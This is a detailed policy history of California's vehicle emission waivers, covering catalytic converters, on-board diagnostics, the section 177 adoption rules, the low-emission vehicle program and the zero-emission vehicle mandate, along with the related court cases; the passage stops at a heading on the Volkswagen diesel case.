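Ohio and 16 other states challenged the EPA's 2022 decision to restore a waiver for an earlier set of California standards. After losing in the D.C. Circuit, they appealed to the Supreme Court. Ohio's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) asked whether Congress may give one state a sovereign power that it denies to all the others.

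The states accepted that federal law can override state law, but they objected that Congress had taken a power away from 49 states and left it with one. They argued that the 13 original states were equal sovereigns when they formed the union and that nothing in the Constitution surrendered their equality with one another. The Constitution gives every state the same number of senators and an equal voice in amending it. The Supreme Court had relied on "equal sovereignty" in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), when it struck down the formula for determining which states needed federal approval to change their voting laws.

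The practical side of the argument is easier to sympathize with. As Ohio pointed out, California's economy is so large that its rules tend to set the market for everyone. Ohio drivers may pay more for a car because of a decision in Sacramento, where they have no vote, and Ohio's legislature can't respond with a standard of its own. The 1966 cutoff makes the inequality permanent, because no other state can ever qualify, even if it has worse air than California or a better idea for cleaning it up.

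The D.C. Circuit rejected the constitutional claim in April 2024. It distinguished *Shelby County* on the ground that elections are a traditional responsibility of the states, whereas the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Nobody disputed that Congress could have barred all 50 states from regulating vehicle emissions, or set different federal standards for different regions. The court saw no reason why Congress could not also leave one state some authority to regulate emissions.

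The judges found support in the Constitution's text, which requires uniform bankruptcy laws and forbids Congress from favoring one state's ports over another's. The framers therefore knew how to require equal treatment when they wanted it. They also let Congress permit individual states to do things the Constitution otherwise prohibits, such as taxing ships by tonnage. As early as 1790 and 1791, Congress gave some states this permission, including Georgia and Maryland. This is probably the most damaging evidence against the states' theory, because it shows that the founding generation gave some states powers that others lacked.

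Supporters of the exemption also have two more concrete arguments. California had a working program before Congress acted, and the 1967 act let it continue. The state's air is also still among the worst in the country, with seven of the ten worst areas for ozone and six of the ten worst for fine particles, according to the court. The air is the better reason today. Having acted first was a good reason not to shut down a program in 1967, but it has little bearing on who should have the power sixty years later. Bad air is a continuing problem, and section 209 at least requires the EPA to consider whether California still needs its standards. People outside California do have representatives in Congress, which gave the state its exemption and can take it away.

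The court left one question open. The states had argued for an absolute ban on unequal treatment. They raised the narrower claim that the exemption was not closely enough related to the problem it addressed only in their reply brief, and the court refused to consider it so late. That claim might be stronger against greenhouse gas standards than against smog standards, since California's smog is plainly local. The Supreme Court declined to hear the states' appeal in December 2024, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, Congress could also give one state a special role in regulating AI.

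### Who can challenge a waiver

Fuel producers in the same case argued instead that climate change was not a "compelling and extraordinary" condition and that California did not need its standards to deal with it. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on this argument because it held that the producers lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. To have standing, a plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant's action caused and that a court ruling would probably remedy.

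The fuel companies' injury was lost sales, since California's rules push carmakers toward vehicles that burn less fuel or none. The court was willing to assume the injury was real but saw no evidence that canceling the waiver would cure it. The waiver ran only through model year 2025, and Ford had told the EPA it needed about seven years' notice of regulatory changes. Carmakers were already selling more zero-emission vehicles in California than the state required. If they would have built the same cars without the waiver, canceling it would not have increased gasoline sales.

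In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed this part of the decision by seven votes to two, in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, took a more commonsense view of the economics. The rules were meant to put more electric vehicles on the road than the market would produce by itself, so removing them would probably lead to at least some additional fuel sales. The producers did not need sworn statements from carmakers about what they would build to show this.

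The Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful or change section 209. But the earlier ruling had let California and the EPA avoid arguing over what "compelling and extraordinary conditions" means. Carmakers, who have the clearest standing to sue, had an incentive not to once they had invested in complying, and several had joined the case on the EPA's side. After *Diamond*, an industry that loses sales when California's rules succeed can sue even if carmakers do not.

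## How catalytic converters and on-board diagnostics spread from California

A waiver lets California enforce its standards only in California. A California rule becomes national only if carmakers decide that one design is cheaper than two, other states copy the rule, or the federal government adopts it. All three happened between the 1970s and the 2000s, but carmakers' own choices mattered less than is usually claimed.

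### The 90 percent cut

CARB counts the catalytic converter among the results of its own rules, but Congress demanded more. On December 31, 1970, it amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975 models to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 models were allowed to. The EPA set the limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Earlier federal law had tied limits to what was already feasible. Judge Leventhal wrote in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that Congress knew the new limits went further, so it added an "escape hatch". The EPA could postpone the limits for one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and could show that effective technology was not available. It also had to find the delay essential to the public interest and take account of a study by the National Academy of Sciences.

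Volvo asked for the extra year in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all in May, though he had little evidence to support the decision. Of the 500 test cars the EPA had data on, only one had met both limits, and no car had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the law required it to keep meeting them.

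The EPA's staff therefore had to predict how the cars would perform. They multiplied each car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. A car that emitted 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons, with a factor of 1.5, was predicted to emit 0.375 grams at 50,000 miles and pass. The staff raised the figures to allow for lead in the fuel and for differences between prototypes and production cars. They lowered them where a company had also been cutting nitrogen oxides, because that made the other pollutants harder to control. They also lowered them on the assumption that the manufacturer would replace the catalyst once. Each adjustment was defensible, but together they left a lot to argue about. The National Academy had also concluded that the technology was "not available at this time".

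The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in February 1973. It accepted that the EPA could forecast progress during the two years before production if it had sound reasons for the forecast. According to the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a hearing record that reprints Ruckelshaus's second decision, the court thought that wrongly refusing a delay, which might disrupt car production and put people out of work, was a greater risk than wrongly granting one, which would leave the air dirtier for longer. It wanted the EPA to show in detail that its method of prediction was reliable.

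### Catalysts in one state first

Test results had improved by the time Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973. Six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits while two more nearly did. He judged that models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass certification.

Ruckelshaus was more worried about manufacturing. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and neither the carmakers nor the catalyst makers had mass-produced the required type. General Motors said it had cut short its normal testing of new machinery to be ready in time. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted such warnings if they had come only from carmakers. But Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst components, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, even though it stood to lose sales from a delay.

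On April 11, 1973, EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus suspended the federal 1975 emissions limits for a year and set interim limits, which were stricter for cars shipped to California.

| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original federal limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
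| Interim federal limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to put a catalyst on every new passenger car sold there, about 10 percent of the national market. He thought most models sold in other states could meet the limits there without one. A 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than a 1973 model, and the catalyst accounted for $57 of that difference. The car would also need unleaded gasoline, because lead ruins the catalyst.

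Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. In Resilience, the legal scholar Ann Carlson describes a state that refused to excuse carmakers and an EPA chief who resisted enormous pressure to deny the waiver. But Time reported in 1973 that the carmakers had asked for another year everywhere except California, where they could try out catalysts. The decision partly supports both accounts. Ford and General Motors had proposed interim California standards that they said would require catalysts on every model sold there, while Chrysler and most foreign manufacturers were reluctant to use them on any 1975 model.

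The decision also shows that the catalyst requirement was partly federal. California had proposed a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but Ruckelshaus wanted a tighter one to make sure carmakers used catalysts. He denied a waiver for the state's limit and imposed a federal limit of 9 grams on cars going to California. He granted waivers for the other two limits, though the state had to keep its existing nitrogen oxide limit of 2.0 grams instead of the 1.5 it had proposed.

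His reasons for choosing California were mostly practical. Through CARB, the state already had the legal machinery to enforce separate standards, which made it a much more attractive place to try this than a state without such an agency. Its major cities were far from other states, so it had fewer out-of-state cars. It also had the most severe car pollution, in Los Angeles.

### Beyond California

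General Motors was soon fitting catalysts to 85 percent of its cars, according to an item in the Congressional Record. The figure covers only one company, but many of those cars must have been sold outside California. General Motors used catalysts more widely because they improved fuel economy. Engineers had been detuning engines to reduce emissions, which wasted fuel. With a catalyst to clean the exhaust, they could tune the engine for efficiency again, and the savings more than covered the added cost. The same item mocks General Motors for calling catalysts "really out of the question" in 1973, which is a little unfair, since the company had offered to put them on its California cars.

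The federal government repeatedly delayed its original limits. In January 1975 President Ford proposed national standards based on a modified version of California's, according to the White House (1975), but by June he wanted to change that proposal, citing fuel economy and newly recognized health risks from the catalysts. Federal standards reached 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons with 1980 models and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide with 1981 models, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Congress had set these targets first, but California applied the hydrocarbon limit to 1977 models, three years before the country as a whole.

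### On-board diagnostics

A catalyst can fail without the driver noticing. Chrysler told the EPA in 1973 that a car with a failed catalyst sometimes drove better. On-board diagnostics deal with this by having the car's computer check its emission controls.

In 1986 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required on-board diagnostics on all new vehicles from the 1988 model year, along with a "check engine" light to warn the driver, according to the agency. The early systems looked mainly for outright failures in the fuel system, the sensors and the valve that recirculates exhaust gas. A second version, OBD II, began with 1994 models and also had to detect gradual deterioration. It covers the catalyst, engine misfires, oxygen sensors and fuel vapor leaks, among other things.

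For most of the parts that on-board diagnostics had to monitor, CARB specified the result and left the method to the manufacturer. The dashboard warning light generally had to come on before a fault pushed emissions above one and a half times the legal limit. To monitor the catalyst, carmakers usually put one oxygen sensor in front of it and another behind. A healthy catalyst stores and releases oxygen, so the reading behind it stays fairly steady while the one in front swings up and down. As the catalyst wears out, the two readings become more alike. CARB also required a standard plug and standard fault codes so that independent garages could read the codes.

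The federal government followed quickly. In the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, Congress ordered the EPA to require diagnostics on new cars nationwide, and the EPA's 1993 rule let manufacturers comply by meeting California's requirements. The European Union adopted a similar requirement in 1998, which applied to new gasoline models from 2000 and to diesel cars from 2003.

CARB asked the EPA in August 1990 for a waiver permitting its 1994 diagnostic rules, and the EPA granted it in October 1996, according to the National Research Council. By then a federal diagnostics rule was already in force. Other states did not need to copy California's rule, because Congress had made diagnostics a national requirement.

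### How another state adopts California's standards

Congress added Section 177 to the Clean Air Act in 1977, when many states were struggling to meet federal air quality deadlines. These states could tighten the rules for factories and power plants but not for new cars. Section 177 let them adopt California's car standards, on conditions meant to keep carmakers from facing a third set of standards beyond the federal and California ones.

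Before a state can adopt California's emission standards, it must have an EPA-approved plan for meeting the national air quality standards. Its emission standards must be identical to ones for which California has a waiver, and both California and the other state must adopt them at least two years before the model year in which they take effect. The state does not need the EPA's permission to adopt them. It can do so before the EPA has decided on California's waiver, but it cannot enforce them until the EPA grants it.

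In 1990 Congress also barred states from blocking the sale of a car certified in California, or doing anything that would force a manufacturer to build a "third vehicle" different from both the California and the federal models. Carmakers argued in court that New York could force them to build a third vehicle even if its standards were identical to California's, for example because its gasoline was different or its winters weakened electric car batteries. The courts disagreed, ruling that a manufacturer that altered its cars for New York was making a marketing decision the state had not compelled.

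The requirement that state standards be identical to California's still leaves states some choices, according to the National Research Council. They can adopt California's car standards without its heavy truck standards, or leave out its zero-emission quota, because the EPA regards these as separable. They can also enforce the standards in their own way, as long as this is no more burdensome than in California. But when California revises a standard, a state that has adopted it must either revise its own to match or return to the federal standard. It cannot set a standard between the two.

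States made little use of section 177 at first. In the California Air Resources Board (CARB) list *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022), the earliest model year for any state besides California is 1993, for New York. The Congressional Research Service attributed about 40 percent of new light-duty registrations to California and the 17 adopting states in 2025. California's own share of sales was 11.0 percent in CARB's 2021 list, and New York's was 6.1 percent. The 40 percent figure overstates the reach of any single California rule because it includes states that adopted only some of the rules. Pennsylvania, for instance, adopted the exhaust limits but not the zero-emission quota.

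When the EPA considers a waiver for California, it does not take account of the effect on these other states, because it decided in 1993 that section 209 gave it no authority to do so. Yet its decision can determine the rules for more than a third of the car market.

### The low-emission standards of 1990

A 1988 state law required CARB to achieve the greatest possible reduction in vehicle emissions. CARB responded in 1990 with its low-emission vehicle program, which included the first quota for zero-emission vehicles.

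For gasoline cars, the program replaced a single limit with an average. Manufacturers could certify each model in one of several classes, as long as the average across all the cars they sold met a target for organic gases, which are mostly hydrocarbons. The target fell from 0.25 grams per mile for 1994 models to 0.062 grams for 2003 models. If half of a company's cars emitted 0.10 grams and half emitted 0.04, its average was 0.07, just low enough to meet the 2001 target. Averaging gave engineers more time for the most difficult models. A company that beat the target earned credit it could save or sell to a competitor.

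Carmakers said they could not meet the standards in the time available, and CARB also misjudged how they would do it. Most of a modern car's pollution comes just after a cold start, before the catalyst has warmed up, so CARB expected companies to install electrically heated catalysts. Instead, they developed catalysts that could withstand more heat and mounted them closer to the engine, where they warmed up faster. This was simpler and, for smaller engines, cheaper than CARB had estimated. For an eight-cylinder Ford Crown Victoria, the actual cost was $152, close to the $139 CARB had predicted.

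In October 1991 thirteen northeastern states pledged to adopt the program under section 177. Only New York, Massachusetts and Maine adopted it in the next two years, but that was enough to worry the industry. In the fall of 1993 carmakers offered to sell cleaner cars than federal law required in the other 49 states if the northeastern states gave up California's program, particularly its zero-emission quota.

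The negotiations lasted more than four years. The EPA needed a voluntary agreement because the 1990 amendments barred it from imposing the next round of federal standards before the 2004 model year. In a separate deal in 1996, seven carmakers promised CARB they would introduce low-emission cars nationwide in return for relief from the early years of the quota. The EPA finalized the National Low Emission Vehicle program in early 1998, and the cars arrived in the Northeast in 1999 and in the rest of the country in 2001. New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont refused to join because they wanted to keep the quota and California's standards for medium-duty vehicles.

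The EPA calculated that, even without those four states, the Northeast would get cleaner air from the national program than from adopting California's rules state by state, because the program started earlier and many cars on northeastern roads came from elsewhere.

The National Research Council concluded that the national program could not have existed without California's standards and the right of other states to copy them. It also took the carmakers' offer as proof that meeting two standards is a real burden. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is less secure because the carmakers also made the offer to escape the zero-emission quota. They might have spent a lot to avoid that quota even if meeting two standards had cost them nothing.

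Mandatory federal standards, known as Tier 2, followed with 2004 models. Like California's standards, they used fleet averages and a choice of certification classes. They also required low-sulfur gasoline, which California already had. Drawing partly on CARB's cost work, the EPA estimated that the standards would cost about $70 per car at first and $42 later. For 2030, it estimated benefits of $25 billion, nearly all from fewer early deaths, and costs of $5.3 billion. According to the council, the standards were as strict as they were mainly because California's program had succeeded.

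### One design or two

Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 of one model nationwide each year, and meeting California's standard adds $100 to the cost of each car. The company can build every car to that standard or keep a cheaper version for the other states. A second version requires separate engineering, certification and inventory, which cost, say, $15 million a year.

| | California only (11% of sales) | California and adopting states (40%) |
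|---|---|---|
| Cars sold in other states | 178,000 | 120,000 |
| Cost of building those cars to California's standard | $17.8 million | $12.0 million |
| Cost of a second version | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Cheaper choice | Two versions | One version |

If only California has the standard, the company builds two versions of the model. When other states adopt the standard, the company can sell fewer cars of the cheaper version, and saving $100 on each of them no longer justifies building it. California's standard then becomes the de facto national standard for this model.

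The company is indifferent between one design and two when the extra cost per car equals $15 million divided by the number of cars sold in the other states. This break-even cost is about $84 if California acts alone and $125 if the adopting states join it. The ratio of the two figures depends only on the market shares (0.89 ÷ 0.60 is about 1.5), so Section 177 raises the break-even cost by about half, whatever the fixed cost or the model's sales. That increase helps, but it is too small to bring an expensive technology to the remaining states.

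Actual estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. CARB expected one of the stricter classes in its proposed 1998 standards to add $71 to the cost of a passenger car and $184 to that of a larger pickup or sport utility vehicle. On the assumptions above, a manufacturer would build one version of the car and two of the truck. Diagnostics are a good candidate for a single design because much of the expense is in developing software, which costs almost nothing to copy. The catalysts of 1975 saved enough fuel that General Motors wanted them even outside California. The convenience of a single design would not have justified the expense, since putting them on nine million cars outside the state, at $57 each, would have cost about $513 million a year.

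### Testing the California effect

David Vogel described the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Companies that want to sell in a large, rich market must meet its standards. Once they have paid for the technology, they gain if other governments make their competitors do the same, so they may stop opposing stricter rules elsewhere and even lobby for them. Vogel contrasted this with the "Delaware effect", in which jurisdictions compete for business by loosening their rules.

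California's market was not large enough to make all carmakers sell its cars nationwide without action by other governments. From 1975 to 1979, the state's limits were stricter than the federal ones for all three main pollutants, yet some manufacturers sold their California models only in the western states. As late as 1990, members of Congress drafting the third-vehicle rule assumed that carmakers built a separate "49-state" car.

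The longer gap that followed, from 1982 to 1993, is harder to interpret. Because California's carbon monoxide limit was looser in those years, some California cars were not legal elsewhere, and carmakers might have kept two versions for that reason alone.

Section 177 cannot explain the spread of catalysts because Congress did not pass it until 1977. It was decisive in the 1990s, though the threat that states would use it mattered more than actual adoptions. When carmakers made their offer, three states had acted and ten others had only promised to.

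Federal adoption probably accounted for most of the spread. It brought diagnostics to every state within a few years and made low-emission cars compulsory in states that had never considered copying California. Even today, about 60 percent of new cars go to buyers in states that have adopted none of California's standards. But federal officials often adopted what California had already shown to work, with cost figures from cars in production. Vogel's theory is about companies and markets, but much of California's influence on Washington came from this kind of evidence.

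Europe's adoption of on-board diagnostics better supports Vogel's argument, because neither section 177 nor an act of Congress could bind the European Union. European carmakers that exported to the United States already had to install the systems in the cars they sold there. But the European rules followed the US federal requirement as well as California's, so the incentive may have come from the whole US market rather than from California alone.

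Evidence from California is useful only to a federal government that wants stricter standards. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to delay the latest federal limits, Tier 4, from model year 2027 to model year 2029 and said it would reconsider them, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

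## The 1990 zero-emission vehicle mandate and its revisions

CARB's 1990 low-emission program required large carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. These had to make up 2 percent of each company's California sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. CARB expected carmakers to meet the quota with electric cars, but it badly misjudged how soon batteries would be good and cheap enough. It canceled the early quotas in 1996 and rewrote the 2003 requirement three times. General Motors eventually crushed most of its first electric cars. Yet by 2025 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were zero-emission vehicles.

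### The forecast behind the quota

CARB's staff did not originally plan a quota. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, reconstructed the decision from hearing transcripts and about 50 interviews. Shortly before the quota appeared in the draft rules, the staff had concluded that electric cars held little promise because the lead-acid batteries of the time cost too much and provided too little range.

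In January 1990 General Motors unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype. The company's chairman, Roger Smith, said the car could travel 124 miles on a charge, but that owners would have to replace the batteries about every 20,000 miles, for $1,500. He said the company was two-thirds of the way to a car it could sell. Many regulators and environmentalists later remembered the announcement as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996. Don Drachand, who ran CARB's vehicle emissions division, and his staff drove the Impact and were extremely impressed. Drachand already thought the state would eventually need zero-emission cars, because Californians were driving more and exhaust controls wear out.

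CARB estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a comparable gasoline car, and at most $3,500 more. It had consulted AeroVironment, an engineering firm that had helped develop the Impact. The estimate apparently left out the home charger, and nobody at CARB had studied whether drivers would accept a short range and long charging times. Andrew Wortman, the only board member with an industry background, warned that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. He moved to delete the quota, but no one seconded the motion.

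CARB knew engines and exhaust well, but it had little experience with electric cars, and the quota entered the program too late for the usual analysis. CARB also discounted the carmakers' objections because they had so often called a limit impossible and then met it. The catalytic converter was the obvious precedent, but electric cars, unlike catalysts, required drivers to change their habits.

Opposition to the mandate was surprisingly mild. Oil companies were busy fighting a proposal to make them sell methanol, and carmakers worried more about limits that would take effect sooner. General Motors expected electric cars to reach about 0.5 percent of its sales, a quarter of the first quota. But CARB had promised to review the mandate every two years, and the company's managers thought they could negotiate the percentages down.

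### The 1996 retreat

In 1995 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) paid four independent battery experts to check whether the 1998 quota was realistic. Over five months they consulted 20 battery developers and manufacturers. According to CARB's *1998 Zero-Emission Vehicle Biennial Program Review* (1998), they found that only improved versions of older batteries would be ready by 1998, and that carmakers did not believe they could sell enough cars using them. A new battery normally took about nine years to go from laboratory cell to working production plant. Nickel-metal hydride, one of the most promising types, was between the third and fifth year of that process, so production could start between 1999 and 2001 if all went well.

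CARB's staff later illustrated the difference between the two generations of batteries with an example. A lead-acid pack cost $1,800 and lasted for 200 charges of 50 miles each, so someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would need a new one every year. A nickel-metal hydride pack might cost $8,400 but would last for 900 charges of 120 miles each, or 108,000 miles, which came to $840 a year over ten years. The nickel-metal hydride pack was much cheaper in the long run, but someone had to pay the full $8,400 up front.

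In March 1996 CARB dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, the seven largest carmakers agreed to sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide, continue battery research, and put up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads by 2000. Cars whose batteries stored more energy per kilogram earned extra credit toward that number, so CARB expected only about 2,000 cars in total. For example, the 104 cars Honda had placed by the end of 1997 earned 1.9 credits each, for a total of 198, almost twice Honda's commitment for 1998.

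General Motors began leasing the EV1, the production version of the Impact, in December 1996 for $399 a month. In CARB's tests it went about 75 miles on a charge, short of the 124 miles Smith had advertised. The company placed 224 EV1s in California by the end of 1997.

### Partial credits and the lawsuits

A second battery panel reported in June 2000. Its report, *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000), estimated that a nickel-metal hydride pack would cost carmakers $9,500 to $13,000 at the volumes needed for the 2003 quota. For an electric car to match a gasoline car's lifetime costs, the pack would have to cost about $7,000 to $9,000 less. Even in mass production it would still cost about $5,000 too much, and the panel thought a breakthrough was unlikely for six to eight years.

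In September 2000, CARB's board voted unanimously to keep the mandate, even though CARB's staff put the extra cost of producing an electric car at $8,000 to $20,000, according to Resources' *Zero Emissions Vehicles*. That was roughly 6 to 15 times the main estimate from 1990.

The California Air Resources Board then made the mandate much easier to meet. Under the 2001 rules, only 2 percentage points of the 10 percent quota had to come from pure zero-emission vehicles, according to the board's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*. Another 2 could come from advanced vehicles such as gasoline-electric hybrids, and 6 from very clean gasoline cars with long warranties on their emission controls. To meet the pure zero-emission share, some companies were selling what The New York Times (2002) called "beefed-up golf carts" alongside a few electric versions of ordinary models.

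The hybrid option, meant as a concession, gave carmakers a way to challenge the whole program. A 1975 federal law sets fuel economy standards and bars states from making rules related to them, and the main purpose of a hybrid is to use less fuel. In January 2002 General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and several California dealers sued on this ground. CARB argued that nobody had to build hybrids. But in June a federal judge found that the alternatives cost so much more that the rules in effect forced carmakers to build them. He concluded that the carmakers would probably win and barred CARB from enforcing any of the 2001 changes for 2003 and 2004 models, according to CARB's *Description of Litigation Involving the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation*. In July another injunction, in a state court case, blocked the older version of the rules, leaving CARB without an enforceable mandate.

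The Bush administration then sided with the carmakers on appeal, which state officials called a break with past federal practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calif. Overstepped Authority on ‘Clean’ Cars, U.S. Contends*. CARB rewrote the program in April 2003, and the carmakers agreed in August to end their lawsuits. The new rules postponed the percentage requirements to 2005 models and gave companies developing hydrogen fuel-cell cars another option, according to Work Truck (2003). General Motors took back its leased EV1s and crushed most of them.

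The case settled before any court gave a final ruling on the fuel economy argument. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has revived that argument in a complaint against CARB's current standards for cars.

### Tightening the requirement again

The board ordered another redesign in 2008 and combined the mandate with its other car standards in 2012. It raised the percentages again as more electric models came onto the market. In 2022 it adopted a schedule ending in 2035, when every new car sold in California would have to be a zero-emission vehicle or a qualifying plug-in hybrid. Congress voted in 2025 to cancel the waiver for that schedule. The later percentages in the table come from copies of the regulations published by the legal website Justia and by Delaware's environmental agency, DNREC.

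| Year of revision | Requirement for large carmakers |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% of sales from 1998, 5% from 2001, 10% from 2003 |
| 1996 | No quota until 2003, then 10% |
| 2001 | 10% from 2003, but only 2 points from pure zero-emission vehicles |
| 2003 | Percentages start with 2005 models, with a fuel-cell option |
| 2012 | Credits equal to 4.5% of sales in 2018, rising to 22% in 2025 |
| 2022 | 35% of sales in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035 |

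### How the credits work

Since the first version of the mandate, carmakers have been able to save credits for later years or sell them to competitors. The 2025 requirement was 22 percent, so a company that sold 100,000 cars in California that year needed 22,000 credits. A long-range electric car could earn several credits. If each of the company's electric cars earned three, a company relying on these cars alone had to sell about 7,330 of them, or 7.3 percent of its total.

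If the carmaker sold only 5,000 electric cars, it earned 15,000 credits and was 7,000 short. It could have sold another 2,334 electric cars to make up the difference, but if it lost $9,000 on each, that would have cost about $21 million. Buying 7,000 credits at, say, $2,000 each would have cost $14 million. A company that made only electric cars and sold 10,000 of them would have earned 30,000 credits and needed just 2,200, leaving 27,800 to sell.

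Carmakers could therefore meet the 22 percent requirement without 22 percent of their cars being electric. The 2022 rules tie the percentages much more closely to actual sales, but old credits still count for a while. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What the Auto Industry Isn’t Telling You About California’s Clean Vehicle Rules*, a carmaker that used enough of these credits could have met the 35 percent requirement for 2026 even if battery electric cars made up as little as 2 percent of its sales. The group supports the rules and was answering complaints that they were too strict.

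Tesla made more than $500 million from selling credits after 2009, many of them to Fiat Chrysler, according to Capital & Main. That figure predates Fiat Chrysler's 2021 merger into Stellantis, so the total is probably much higher now. Under the credit system, carmakers that fell behind had to pay Tesla, a newcomer. By contrast, the independent firms whose exhaust devices triggered California's 1964 mandate lost their market to the carmakers almost at once.

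### Evidence on what the mandate achieved

CARB commissioned an early study of the mandate's side effects. Burke, Kurani and Kenney (2000), in *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate*, searched US patents for the phrase "electric vehicle" and found that the yearly number rose sharply from 1992, eventually to many times its earlier level. Funding for joint government and industry programs on electric vehicles grew from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000. The timing is consistent with the mandate having had an effect, but other things were changing too, and the phrase may have become fashionable. The study also estimated that the mandate had directly created 767 jobs, but this evidence is weaker still, because only 22 of the 134 companies surveyed replied.

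Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, used patent and sales data from 1990 to 2013 to study individual carmakers, and found that they gradually moved from resisting the mandate toward developing zero-emission vehicles. Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, studied the 21 largest carmakers over nearly the same period and concluded that patents can help evaluate such policies if researchers look at the industry worldwide. That condition is sensible because Japanese and German carmakers have many reasons to file patents besides California's rules.

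The clearest statistical result is about fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards rather than the mandate. Rozendaal and Vollebergh, in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, compared companies' patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that stricter standards led to more patents on electric and fuel-cell cars. This suggests that regulation can steer research, but it doesn't show how much the mandate did so.

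Experts disagreed about how much the mandate had advanced batteries. The 1995 panel thought it had substantially accelerated their development, though the panel's information came largely from battery developers, who wanted the mandate to continue. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) concluded that the program had done little to improve the cost or performance of batteries for electric cars. Both could be right, because a product can remain too expensive even after a lot of research. Anderman and his colleagues had "little doubt" that some of the work had directly helped hybrids, which need only a fraction of the battery capacity of electric cars.

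In 2021 the state auditor criticized CARB for not measuring what each of its transportation programs achieved. According to Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution?* (2023), CARB then hired University of California researchers, who concluded that its programs had helped the electric car market grow but could not separate the mandate's effect from that of rebates and other policies. Thirty-three years after the mandate began, they recommended a fairly basic test, comparing California with states that had no such incentives.

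Claims Journal (2025) reported that hybrids, plug-in hybrids and zero-emission vehicles together made up 44.1 percent of new registrations in California. Hybrids and plug-in hybrids accounted for 19.1 percentage points, leaving 25 percent for zero-emission vehicles, two and a half times the share CARB had wanted by 2003.

### China's version

In 2017 China adopted a credit system modeled partly on California's. Carmakers needed credits for electric and other "new energy" cars equal to 10 percent of their conventional car sales or imports in 2019 and 12 percent in 2020. As in California, one car could earn several credits, and companies could sell surplus credits. China also let carmakers use these credits to make up for missing its fuel consumption targets. California could not have combined the two so openly, because a court had blocked its mandate over its link to fuel economy.

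China's government copied the design of California's mandate, which had been running for years and whose mistakes were on public record. Vogel's California effect does not explain this well, because Chinese carmakers sold almost no cars in California and had no need to follow its rules. China's government also had industrial reasons for wanting electric cars and spent heavily on subsidies, so California's example accounts for part of China's method but not for the size of its market.

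### A costly error or a long investment

The case against the mandate was strongest around 2002. *Driving Emissions to Zero* (Dixon, Porche and Kulick 2002), a study for the RAND Corporation, found that battery electric cars reduced pollution at a very high cost per ton and that this was unlikely to change soon. California could meet federal air quality standards without them, so the study recommended dropping the quota, tightening the limits for all cars and letting manufacturers choose the technology. Resources went further and argued that the mandate would make the air dirtier for the foreseeable future. This could happen if carmakers recovered their losses by charging more for ordinary cars, because some drivers would then keep older, dirtier cars longer.

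These critics were right about the batteries of the time and largely right about where cleaner air would come from, since the mandate's main early result was thousands of very clean gasoline cars and hybrids. But they judged electric cars as a remedy for smog, the mandate's original purpose. Electric cars look more cost-effective once greenhouse gases are also counted and batteries have become much cheaper.

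Supporters can also point to a 2002 complaint by car executives, reported by The New York Times, that the 2 percent requirement forced them to keep alive a technology they would rather have abandoned. For anyone who sees the mandate as a long-term investment, keeping the technology alive was its purpose. The mandate's value depends on whether better batteries would have arrived without it, and they might have, because phone and laptop makers wanted them too.

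Regular review kept the original mistake from doing much more harm. CARB paid outside experts to check its forecast, published their findings and dropped the 1998 quota two years before it was due to take effect. Otherwise, carmakers would have had to sell thousands of cars that few people wanted, and the public might have turned against electric cars altogether.

But review also made the quota less credible. General Motors had counted on weakening it from the start, and the Public Policy Institute of California concluded that the repeated changes may have slowed innovation because companies could not tell how much demand to expect. Battery developers were the most exposed, since a credible quota would have guaranteed them some customers. Anderman and his colleagues estimated that the leading developers had spent $500 million or more in the five years to 2000. Several major programs had already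 closed by then, largely because their backers no longer expected a market for such expensive batteries.

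## The Volkswagen diesel case, 2014 to 2016

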